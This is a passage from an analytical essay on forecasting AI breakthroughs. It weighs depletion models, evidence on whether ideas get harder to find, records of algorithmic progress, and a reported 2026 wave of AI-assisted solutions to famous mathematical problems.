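Decay changes the forecast most for people who think AGI needs several more breakthroughs. At δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one breakthrough falls by about a fifth, but the chance of at least three falls by more than 60%. The decline that Arbesman found for asteroids and mammals corresponds to the second row, although there is no strong reason to expect AI research to follow it.

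Nobody knows δ for AI either, so a forecaster should assign probabilities to several values and update them on the landmarks' dates. Two of the three landmarks after deep learning fall in the second half of the record. Their dates are 1.7 times as likely at a constant rate as at δ = 0.05, and 3.4 times as likely as at δ = 0.1. A forecaster who started with equal weight on the four rows would reach a 75% chance of another breakthrough within ten years and a 7% chance that none ever comes. However, growing research effort may have masked an increase in difficulty.

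### Breakthroughs that shrink

The dates can also mislead if breakthroughs differ in size. *Question 5*, a forum post about AGI timelines, defines breakthroughs as insights that shift the fundamental paradigms of AI. It proposes that forecasters estimate how many remain and how long the next will take, then decide whether each one will speed up, slow down or not affect the arrival of the one after. It compares the accelerating case to a sudoku, in which every square filled in makes the rest easier, and the slowing case to a chess game, in which the opening moves are nearly automatic and later ones take hard thought.

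A commenter replied with an example called "Zeno's breakthrough", in which discoveries arrive faster and faster but each is worth half as much as the last. The table uses the commenter's numbers with a decade as the unit of time. A discovery counts as a breakthrough if it is worth at least 1/16 of the first.

| Discovery | Year | Years since the previous one | Worth | Progress per year | Counted? |
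|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | | 1 | 0.10 | yes |
| 2 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 1/2 | 0.10 | yes |
| 3 | 18.3 | 3.3 | 1/4 | 0.08 | yes |
| 4 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 1/8 | 0.05 | yes |
| 5 | 22.8 | 2.0 | 1/16 | 0.03 | yes |
| 6 | 24.5 | 1.7 | 1/32 | 0.02 | no |

In year 24, a forecaster has seen five breakthroughs at shrinking intervals. These five supplied 97% of all the progress the field will ever make, and every later discovery will be too small to count as a breakthrough. Yet the time-invariant rule, with its window starting at the first breakthrough, gives a 78% chance of another within five years. Extending the trend in the intervals correctly predicts the date of the sixth discovery, but not that it will be too small to count.

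The post's author replied that advances worth 1/8 or 1/16 of the first would hardly count as breakthroughs. The commenter agreed that this eventually becomes obvious, but said that a yes-or-no count hides the slowdown until then. At that point someone can propose a lower threshold and draw a new chart in which breakthroughs are still accelerating. The lower threshold is harder to resist when the decline is gradual. If each discovery were worth 99% of the last, the first 276 would pass a threshold of 1/16 of the first discovery's value.

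Alexander's list may have this problem, since its last two entries came after shorter gaps than the transformer did and were arguably smaller advances. Weighting each advance by its importance, as *More Insight Timelines* proposes, would reveal such a pattern.

Mistaken discoveries can also hide a fall in the discovery rate. Avestimehr and colleagues describe a "contamination trap", in which genuine discoveries become rare while errors keep passing the checks at the same rate. Suppose 90% of an AI system's candidate results are wrong and the checker passes one in a thousand of those. If 1% of candidates are new and correct, and the checker passes them all, about 8% of the newly accepted results are wrong. If only 0.01% are new and correct, 90% of the newly accepted results are wrong. For the same number of candidates, genuine discoveries have then fallen 100-fold, but the count of newly accepted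 results has fallen only about 11-fold.

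## Evidence on whether ideas get harder to find

Forecasters cannot tell from a short list of AI landmarks how fast depletion lowers the discovery rate, so they look to fields with longer records. They usually start with *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. Davidson used Jones's growth model to define a trial.

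They define research productivity as

growth rate of a technology / effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. This measure therefore includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to less able researchers, because they earn less. An "idea" here is anything that improves the technology by a fixed percentage, so if ideas were not getting harder to find, a constant number of researchers could sustain exponential growth indefinitely.

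### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. In the 2017 working paper version of their article, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the research effort behind these doublings rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014. The growth rate stayed the same, so each unit of effort achieved an eighteenth as much, a fall of 6.8% a year. Their narrowest count of the industry's chip research gives an eightfold fall, or 4.8% a year.

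The table shows their results for other fields. For crops, the first figure in each range is based on research on seeds and crop protection, and the second on seed research alone. For diseases, the first is based on all medical publications as the measure of research effort, and the second only on those about clinical trials.

| Field | Period | Yearly growth in effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
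|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 4.2% or 7.8% | −6.2% or −9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 5.0% or 7.9% | −4.4% or −7.3% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7% or 4.5% | −3.3% or −6.1% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.3% or 5.9% | +1.3% or −3.4% |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 6.0% | −3.5% |
| Cancer, years of life saved | 1975–2006 | 4.0% or 8.5% | −0.6% or −5.1% |
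| Heart disease, years of life saved | 1968–2011 | 3.6% or 7.1% | −3.7% or −7.2% |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 4.3% | −5.1% |

For the whole economy, the measure of technology is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that produced it. Research effort rose 23-fold while growth in total factor productivity fell by almost half, so research productivity, the growth per unit of research effort, fell 41-fold. It declined by 5.1% a year, which means it halved about every 14 years.

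Research productivity has sometimes risen, as it did for cotton on the broader count and for cancer until the mid-1980s. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each clinical-trial publication on cancer then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. A forecaster who assumes that depletion begins with the first discovery could therefore be wrong about a young field.

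### How growing effort hides depletion

Drug approvals are the closest of these cases to a list of breakthroughs, because they are a direct count of discoveries. Approvals showed little trend for decades, even though companies were putting far more effort into getting each one. Someone who fitted a Poisson process to the dates alone would have wrongly concluded that drugs were no harder to find than before.

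If effort grows at a rate g and depletion lowers the discovery rate per unit of effort at a rate δ, the overall discovery rate after t years is

λe^((g − δ)t).

If the number of researchers grows by 5% a year (g) and discoveries per researcher fall by 5% a year (δ), the number of researchers doubles every 14 years while each finds half as much, so discoveries keep arriving at the same rate. If the number of researchers then stopped growing, the discovery rate would begin to fall by 5% a year. A steady discovery rate therefore shows only that g and δ are about equal. Projecting that rate forward assumes that the number of researchers will keep growing.

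Better tools can also offset depletion. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short forum post, argues that people get better at finding ideas as ideas get harder to find, and that over the long run of history the improvement has usually been faster. A researcher with a better computer achieves more, so Bloom and colleagues' figures already include this benefit. They still show declines over several decades in which tools improved.

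The declines in the table are still not quite δ, because effort was growing. Bloom and colleagues suggest a model in which research gets harder as technology advances, not simply as time passes:

growth rate = αA^(−β)S.

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For chips, β is only 0.2, so each doubling of density lowers research productivity by 13%. For the whole economy, β is 3.4, so each doubling of A lowers research productivity by about 90%. Research productivity still fell faster per year for chips than for the whole economy, because the chip industry kept expanding its research and density doubled so many times.

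With constant effort, technology would advance more slowly and so would depletion. If research productivity is currently falling at a rate r, the model gives a growth rate after t years of

initial growth rate / (1 + rt).

According to this formula, if chip makers had kept their research at its 1971 level, density would still have been growing by about 9% a year in 2014. Research productivity would have fallen about fourfold, or an average of 3.2% a year, instead of 18-fold.

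In this model the discovery rate eventually falls as 1/t, so the breakthrough is certain to come if researchers keep working. Assuming exponential decay at 5% a year instead gave a 9% chance that no breakthrough would ever follow Alexander's landmarks, but there is little reason in these data to prefer an exponential.

### Disputes about the measurements

The main dispute is over whether to measure research productivity by percentage growth or by absolute gains. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of American corn between 1980 and 2008. Research effort was roughly constant, and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from about 100 to 150 bushels per acre, the annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Corn research therefore became about 1.4% less productive each year by Bloom and colleagues' standard, which uses percentage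 growth, but its productivity did not change by the standard of critics who count bushels.

Economists use percentages because their models link growth in living standards to percentage growth in technology. Forecasters of breakthroughs need a different reason to use them. If AGI requires a fixed amount of progress and each discovery contributes the same amount, progress should be measured in absolute terms, and the corn data give a δ of zero. Percentages make more sense for AI if each new capability requires multiplying efficiency by some factor, as in the scaling laws.

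A second group of critics questions what Bloom and colleagues measure. Clancy reports one contributor's point that chip makers also pursue goals other than density, such as energy efficiency. Others object that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, so diminishing returns to each existing kind hardly matter. This is a serious objection for anyone interested in breakthroughs. Bloom and colleagues reply that medicine and the economy as a whole have both benefited from a succession of new technologies, and research productivity still fell in both.

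Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one possible exception to their conclusion. All the extra researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number looked for new kinds of product and found them as easily as ever. They think this unlikely, because no growth model explains why the second group would stay the same size as the population grew. But their data don't rule it out, and this is the case in which their rates of decline would be least informative about breakthroughs.

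The strongest recent challenge to the claim that ideas get harder to find is Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues' *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), which measures ideas by patents. They find that American firms now get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady over four decades. The growth that patents do not explain has declined. The 2025 version also reports little sign of a general decline in high-quality patenting.

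The steady link between patents and growth is evidence against the objection that firms now patent smaller ideas. If Fort and colleagues are right, much of the fall in economy-wide research productivity isn't caused by ideas running out. However, their findings don't account for the falling returns in chips and crops, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology itself. Most patents also cover advances far smaller than the transformer, so a steady supply of patents is weak evidence about rare, large discoveries.

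Some of the measured decline could come from duplicated work. If two teams make the same discovery, the second adds effort but no result. Bloom and colleagues adjust for this by raising the number of researchers to the power 3/4, so that doubling the researchers yields only 68% more ideas. This lowers the yearly decline for chips from 6.8% to 5.1%. Using the square root, which they consider extreme, lowers it to 3.4%. They leave this correction out of their main results, partly because duplication should matter less when effort grows gradually and partly because researchers don't agree on its size.

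The wage data matter less to the results. The 2019 online appendix recalculates them assuming that skilled wages grew one percentage point a year faster, which shrinks the annual decline in research productivity by about a point, to 4.1% for the economy and 5.8% for chips.

Clancy concludes that, with few exceptions, constant percentage growth has required more and more research. This may be because ideas inherently get harder to find, or because of how institutions organise research. For example, companies have withdrawn from basic science, and scientists increasingly chase citations. If institutions are the cause, the decline in research productivity could be reversed, and it would tell us less about a new field with different institutions.

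### Large and small advances in AI

Researchers usually measure progress in AI algorithms by how much less computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. An influential estimate put the gain for language models at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, a doubling about every eight months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which discoveries produced this gain.

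The researchers first took small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the encoding of word order. Most changes saved less than half the computation. All the tested advances since the LSTM, including the transformer, gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with other studies' estimates for untested advances, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

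Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending these trends to 2023 computing budgets gives the following breakdown.

| Advance | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
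| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller advances | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two large advances account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The researchers could not explain a further 6.5-fold gain. If all of it came from small improvements, the two large advances' share would fall to a little over 70%.

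The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest models had only 29 million parameters. It is also sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned. But the two large advances still accounted for most of the explained gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25%.

These results show that one breakthrough can look like years of steady discovery. Relative to LSTMs, the efficiency of the latest models grows by about 63% a year because larger budgets get more out of the same transformer, but relative to an ordinary transformer it doesn't grow at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a future leap in algorithms may likewise bring little until developers have enough computing power to exploit it.

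In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) study progress after the transformer by training models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better methods a 3.7-fold gain. The joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so small advances do add up. However, the experiments were small, and some of the methods tested mainly help developers train much larger models.

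Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering of the same web pages. Patel and Han note that filtering uses up a finite stock, which is a direct example of depletion. Synthetic data might replenish the stock, but they did not test this. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI also thinks that data and a few scale-dependent advances may explain most of the measured gains. It warns that changing some assumptions can shift the estimates almost tenfold.

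### Four records of algorithmic progress

Public records with fixed hardware avoid some of these difficulties. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* collects several, with data up to August 2026. The table shows the four most relevant. The two "speedruns" are competitions to train a model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Gurobi is commercial software for planning and scheduling problems, and Stockfish is a chess program.

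| Record | Measure | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | About 700-fold faster from 2019 to 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | Latest acknowledged record about 23% below the previous 2.59 seconds |
| Gurobi | Speed on a fixed set of problems | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| Stockfish | Playing strength on one machine | About 675 Elo points from 2013 to 2026 |

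Gurobi's speed gains have slowed. Its four releases made it 1.4 times faster in total, or about 9% a year, whereas a 2013 review by Katja Grace found that some algorithms for the same kind of problem had roughly doubled in speed every year. The last release looks especially weak, but one release isn't enough to establish a new trend.

The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year for 13 years, with no slowdown. On the Elo scale, a 50-point advantage means an expected score of 57%, and equal gains in points are equal percentage gains in the odds of winning. Bloom and colleagues would choose this measure of progress.

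The speedruns are harder to interpret. Contestants made little progress on nanoGPT from January to August 2025 but have made regular progress since. Some of the earlier gains came from adopting methods that AI companies already used. An AI system set the latest acknowledged CIFAR-10 record, though the improvement was not unusually large for the competition. Someone has since claimed a time of 1.828 seconds, which the organisers had not acknowledged when METR compiled its data.

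METR sees no clear acceleration in any of the four series, despite five AI-attributed contributions to nanoGPT. AI companies may be making faster progress in private. The public series end in August, before Gurobi's 2026 release, which could by itself change the finding for Gurobi. METR also gives no figures for research effort, so ideas for improving Stockfish could be getting harder to find despite its steady gains, if its developers now work harder for each point.

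### Can small improvements replace breakthroughs?

People who debate AI timelines on forums disagree about how far such small gains can go. Some argue that breakthroughs are essential because invention proceeds by jumps. Nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, they say, or the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT. They add that gradual search works only if each intermediate design is useful, and there may be no chain of useful designs between a language model and AGI.

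Their opponents reply that progress can be gradual without such a chain if there are many independent sources of improvement. They cite a stage of the nanoGPT speedrun in which 21 changes to almost every part of the system cut training time 15-fold. They also say that the transformer was less of a jump than it seems. Attention, its central mechanism, was used in machine translation three years earlier, and transformers changed how fast language models improved but did not cause a sudden jump.

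Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support both sides. The transformer contributed far more than all the small improvements they tested, but its advantage grew with computing power, which would produce that kind of change in slope. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence against breakthroughs. But the 21 nanoGPT changes averaged a gain of 14% each, and about 45 gains of that size, compounded, would match the transformer's 352-fold gain. If researchers can keep finding such changes, efficiency can keep rising without another advance as large as the transformer.

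Higher efficiency may not be enough to produce continual learning. Hundreds of small improvements could bring it about if it emerges once a model is sufficiently large and well trained, but faster training of current systems won't produce it if it needs a kind of system that nobody has designed. The speedruns can't show which is true, because contestants know from the start that the target is achievable. Small improvements could still help indirectly, by letting researchers test more ideas with the same computers.

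### A plausible range for δ

For a ten-year forecast, the useful figure is the average yearly fall in the discovery rate if research effort stays at its present level. The table shows this figure, calculated from the declines above using the model in which each discovery makes the next one harder. The AI row assumes that algorithms improved steadily while research effort grew by 11% a year, the growth rate Davidson found for AI publications.

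| Evidence | Initial yearly fall | Average over 10 years | Average over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US corn at constant effort | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| New drugs | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| US economy | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Moore's law | 6.8% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| AI algorithms | 11% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The last row is the most relevant but the least reliable. Many people who publish on AI don't work on language models, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that much of the steady improvement came from larger computing budgets. If so, the flow of new ideas may have slowed and δ could be higher, though correcting for duplicated work would lower δ.

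Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI software has improved faster than research effort has grown, despite diminishing returns. This implies a β below 1, as with chips. But a low β does not by itself make δ small, because when progress is steady, research productivity falls each year at the same rate as effort grows, whatever β is.

A δ of about 0.04 is a reasonable central estimate for the next ten years, with a range from zero to 0.07. Zero is possible because absolute gains in corn and patents per unit of research have not declined, and because nobody has measured depletion for breakthroughs themselves. Values above 0.07 are possible for AI, but evidence from other fields gives them little support when research effort is held constant.

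Suppose that growing effort exactly offset depletion between 2010 and 2026, and effort now stops growing. With a δ of 0.04, the chance of another of Alexander's landmarks within ten years falls from 86% to 81%, and the chance of at least three falls from 42% to 33%. With a δ of 0.07, these chances fall to 77% and 27%.

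## Open problems in mathematics as a test of a constant rate

Data on chips, crops and patents are indirect evidence about breakthroughs, because most of the advances behind them are small. Mathematics has a record of rarer and larger discoveries. Its famous conjectures are precise statements, and we know when each was proposed and, for many, when it was resolved. If every conjecture has the same constant chance of being resolved in any given year, the share still open should decay exponentially with age.

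### The record before 2026

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes how the research group AI Impacts tested for a constant rate. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020.

Many of the conjectures were still open, so averaging the completed waits would have made the typical wait look too short. The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each age at which a conjecture was solved, the estimator takes all the conjectures known to have stayed open until that age and calculates the fraction that stayed open past it. Multiplying these fractions gives the survival curve.

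Suppose mathematicians solved three conjectures after 10, 40 and 60 years, and two others are still open after 30 and 90 years. Four of the five stayed open past year 10. The 30-year-old conjecture then leaves the count, because nobody knows how much longer it will stay open. Two of the remaining three stayed open past year 40, and one of those two stayed open past year 60. The estimated share still open after 60 years is therefore 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 27%. Leaving out the two open conjectures would have given an estimate of zero.

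An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the AI Impacts data closely. That half-life gives a discovery rate of ln 2 / 117, or about 0.6% per conjecture per year, and a mean wait of 169 years. This matches the rate of about 1/170 that Davidson used for conjectures.

Bergal lists several possible biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate look too high. Very hard conjectures may become more famous, which would make it look too low. Recent solutions are also easier to remember, and the last hundred years of the curve have few data points.

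The close fit is a little surprising. Conjectures surely differ in difficulty, and the easy ones should be resolved first, so the curve ought to flatten with age. The fit may be close because the number of mathematicians grew enormously over the same period. A conjecture from 1800 had few people working on it at first and many later, which could have offset the greater difficulty of the conjectures that remained open. A good exponential fit therefore doesn't show that any single conjecture had a constant chance of being resolved.

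Lists of problems drawn up in advance depend less on what people remember. METR tracks several such lists, with data up to August 2026. The table shows the constant rate that would have produced the share solved by the end of 2025.

| List | Solved by the end of 2025 | Yearly rate per problem | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900), all items | 12 of 28 | 0.4% | 155 years |
| Hilbert's problems, without nine vague, partial or disputed items | 12 of 19 | 0.8% | 87 years |
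| Smale's problems (1998) | 4 of 18 | 0.9% | 74 years |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 1 of 7 | 0.6% | 112 years |
| Ben Green's open problems (2018) | 13 of 101 | 2.0% | 35 years |

The three famous lists give rates close to the one from Wikipedia, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Millennium figure depends on a single event, the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The lists also overlap. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is both a Millennium problem and part of Hilbert's eighth problem.

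Green's list, which is mostly about additive combinatorics and number theory, is the best of these for measuring a rate because it has the most problems, though it isn't perfectly fixed because Green has revised it over the years. Mathematicians solved 13 of its 101 problems from 2019 to 2025, at a steady pace of just under two a year. At a rate of 0.6% a year, they would have solved about four, and the chance of solving 13 or more would have been about 1 in 3,000. Evidently, an active researcher's working list contains easier problems than a list of conjectures that became famous because nobody could solve them, or it gets more attention per problem.

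Another of METR's series seems to show depletion. The Open Problems Project lists 78 problems in computational geometry. Researchers had solved 13 by 2010 but only four more since. METR doesn't know when each problem joined the list, so it can't calculate the rate at which they were solved.

### The wave of 2026

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in discrete geometry. In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. At the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. By mid-August, three more problems on Green's list had been solved, one of them only in part. At the old rate, we would expect about one solution, with a roughly 10% chance of three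 or more, so METR had good reason to call the evidence from such lists weak.

Much stronger evidence soon followed. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about fluid flow. On 6 October it released solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Mathematicians would have needed about ten years to solve that share at 0.6% a year, or about three years at the rate for Green's list.

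The solutions took an average of about three hours of computing each with OpenAI's public models, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the work came from a single prompt, with little effort to get the most out of the model.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the two organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day.

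*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the best overall measure of the wave. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, then counts how many of the top 100 were resolved in each period. AI and mathematicians resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

A rate of 0.6% a year predicts 0.3 solutions among 100 problems in six months. The actual number was about a hundred times higher, but the two lists contain different kinds of problem. AI Impacts used conjectures that Wikipedia mentions, including some that mathematicians settled long ago, and its rate is an average over centuries in which far fewer people did mathematics. The problems on djbinder's list are ones that people write papers about, so they have active researchers and a body of theory to build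 on. If the counts include papers written after a solution, solving a problem could also help to put it on the list.

Djbinder's own baseline avoids this mismatch. It is fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, or less than half a solution every six months. The rate in 2026 was therefore at least about 70 times the earlier average, and 16 times the pace of the best previous year. No plausible difference between the lists could explain a change this large.

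Problems that attract more attention were also solved more often. OpenAI's October release covered 9% of the 4,000 problems tried, including special cases. It covered 90 (18%) of the 500 that AI models had judged most important, which ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) tracks. The share was 32% for djbinder's top 100, though over a longer period. AI companies probably tried harder on famous problems. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents on Navier–Stokes, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A count of famous problems may therefore overstate how much faster an ordinary one will be solved.

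Counterexamples, which might have been easy to find by prolonged search, were also a minority of these results. They make up 21% of OpenAI's October results. In djbinder's top 300, they make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### A series that looked exhausted

The exponent of matrix multiplication shows that a slowdown can be misleading. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers by the textbook method takes about n³ operations. The exponent, ω, is the smallest power of n that methods can get arbitrarily close to as n grows. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

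Researchers lowered the best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. After 2010, six improvements lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) described one of these gains, of about a hundred-thousandth, as typical of recent work. At the post-2010 pace, reaching 2.25 would take about 700 years. In August 2026, METR saw no sign of acceleration.

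OpenAI's October release lowered the bound to 9/4 (2.25), a drop about 50 times as large as the previous six combined. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page paper, only partly checked by computer, claiming that no method can do better. If the proof holds, the long-standing conjecture that ω is 2 is false, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by the prospect of proving any limit above 2 than by the number itself.

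The shrinking gains up to 2024 were good evidence that one approach was running out. Theorists had already proved that the approach behind the recent records, even in generalised form, could not get below about 2.31. A depletion curve would have fitted the record extremely well that year, but it would have been poor evidence that almost nothing was left to discover about the problem itself. If OpenAI's November proof is correct, the problem is now exhausted, because the upper and lower bounds meet.

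### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

After the proof appeared, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a week earlier forecasters had still expected it in 2035. This is broadly true of the forecasting site Metaculus. Mowshowitz reproduced the site's forecast from just before the announcement and noted that it had been in the 2040s as recently as July. But many Metaculus users rarely update their predictions, so Mowshowitz suggests that they really expected the proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026.

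Other forecasts were no better. On 16 October, the mathematician Terence Tao guessed "maybe 2050". Ten days earlier, OpenAI's release had included the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip of the region where they might have been, a large step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had also said in August that it didn't expect Claude's methods at the time to lead to a proof.

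The models in earlier sections would have done just as badly. At the end of 2025 the hypothesis was 166 years old. Lindy's law gave it a 1/167 chance of being resolved in the next year, and the 117-year half-life gave almost the same figure, 0.6%. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05%, while the half-life gives 0.06%.

Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. That is well above the historical rate, which gives about 3% even for a full twelve months with five such problems open. One success doesn't refute a 10% forecast, and the superforecasters at least allowed for AI.

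A few people did expect the proof. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. With so many predictions, a few were likely to be right by luck.

Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI, and his draft of more than 900 pages still had gaps when Alpöge published. If Masullo's proof works, a human might have settled the question at about the same time, and the published Riemann proof would be weaker evidence about AI, though the other 31 problems on djbinder's list would still need explaining.

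### Rates depend on the searchers

The open problems of January 2026 were no easier by November, but a new kind of searcher had started work on them. The old rate of 0.6% a year described the conjectures together with the people trying to prove them. One can write the rate for problem i as

λᵢ = s × eᵢ,

where eᵢ is how easy the problem is and s is the strength of the search. The record of solutions contains only the product. If every problem were half as easy and the search twice as strong, the dates would look the same, so a forecaster who sees a steady rate can't tell how it would respond to a change in s.

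Davidson's trials based on research effort are a partial answer, since they allow s to grow. But to use them here, a forecaster would have needed to know in advance how many years of human work three hours of a model's computing could replace, and the old record contained no information about that.

It is possible to allow for a new searcher without knowing when one will arrive. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a wave like this one during 2026, with 32% of famous problems falling, and otherwise expected the old rate. The chance of a solution for any one of these problems was then

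0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 32% = 3.7%.

This forecast is six times the historical figure, and more than five-sixths of it comes from the unlikely scenario, so measuring the old rate more carefully would improve it little. Changing the half-life from 117 years to 60 would raise the forecast by about half a percentage point, while doubling the chance of a new searcher would raise it by three percentage points.

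### Is the remainder harder?

If the new searchers have only solved the problems that suit them, the wave of solutions could end soon. The table gives three possibilities for djbinder's 100 problems, all consistent with 32 solutions in the first six months. It assumes that AI systems don't improve and that nobody adds new problems. The second row uses the varied pool from the section on depletion, with its speed adjusted to fit the 32 solutions.

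| Assumption | First six months | Second six months | Third six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 problems equally hard for AI | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| Difficulty varies widely | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| AI can solve only 40 of them, all equally hard | 32 | 6 | 1 |

If only a handful more problems are solved in the first half of 2027, the third row will look about right. If twenty or more are solved, either the remaining problems are not much harder or AI systems have improved enough to compensate. As with drug approvals, a steady count can't distinguish between these explanations.

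The most useful evidence would be a list of the problems that the model failed to solve in October, but OpenAI has not released one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). More than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems remained unsolved, which suggests that many were much harder for the model than those it solved. But failure in a single sweep, at about three hours per solution, is weak evidence of what a longer search could do. The Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved in October, and a different model working with a mathematician solved it 45 days later.

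A second sweep shows how much the choice of problems matters. From 26 November, volunteers ran their own AI agents on tens of thousands of open problems through the website Left to Solve, which reported 2,616 solutions within days. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that many of the solved problems came from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. Other solutions were already known or answered a question that someone had mistranslated into Lean. Adding these to the 32 on djbinder's list would give a much larger total with no clear meaning.

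ProofAtlas also moves solved problems to an archive and replaces them with new ones, so its top 500 always consists of problems that are open or under review. This keeps the list useful for mathematicians, but anyone measuring the share of problems solved has to use a fixed edition.

Some mathematicians worry that good new problems will become scarce. In September, Tao (2026) compared this to a country that is short of drinking water although it is surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as the value of some remote digit of pi, but few lead to further insight. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians used to produce new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and that the supply may not recover if AI settles the old ones without that struggle. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) sketches a future in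 which progress stalls even though AI is superhuman at mathematics, but he presents it as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction.

This matters for the depletion models because the discovery rate stays above a floor only if research opens up new questions. The worry is still speculative, since mathematicians have barely begun to study the new proofs and AI may also be good at posing questions.

### How far AI research resembles mathematics

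The 2026 results bear on the sceptical view that people, not current AI systems, will have to find the ideas that AGI still needs. In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge says he suggested the general direction and Claude made many of the decisive advances. This makes it hard to argue that AI systems can contribute only more effort on existing methods, at least in mathematics.
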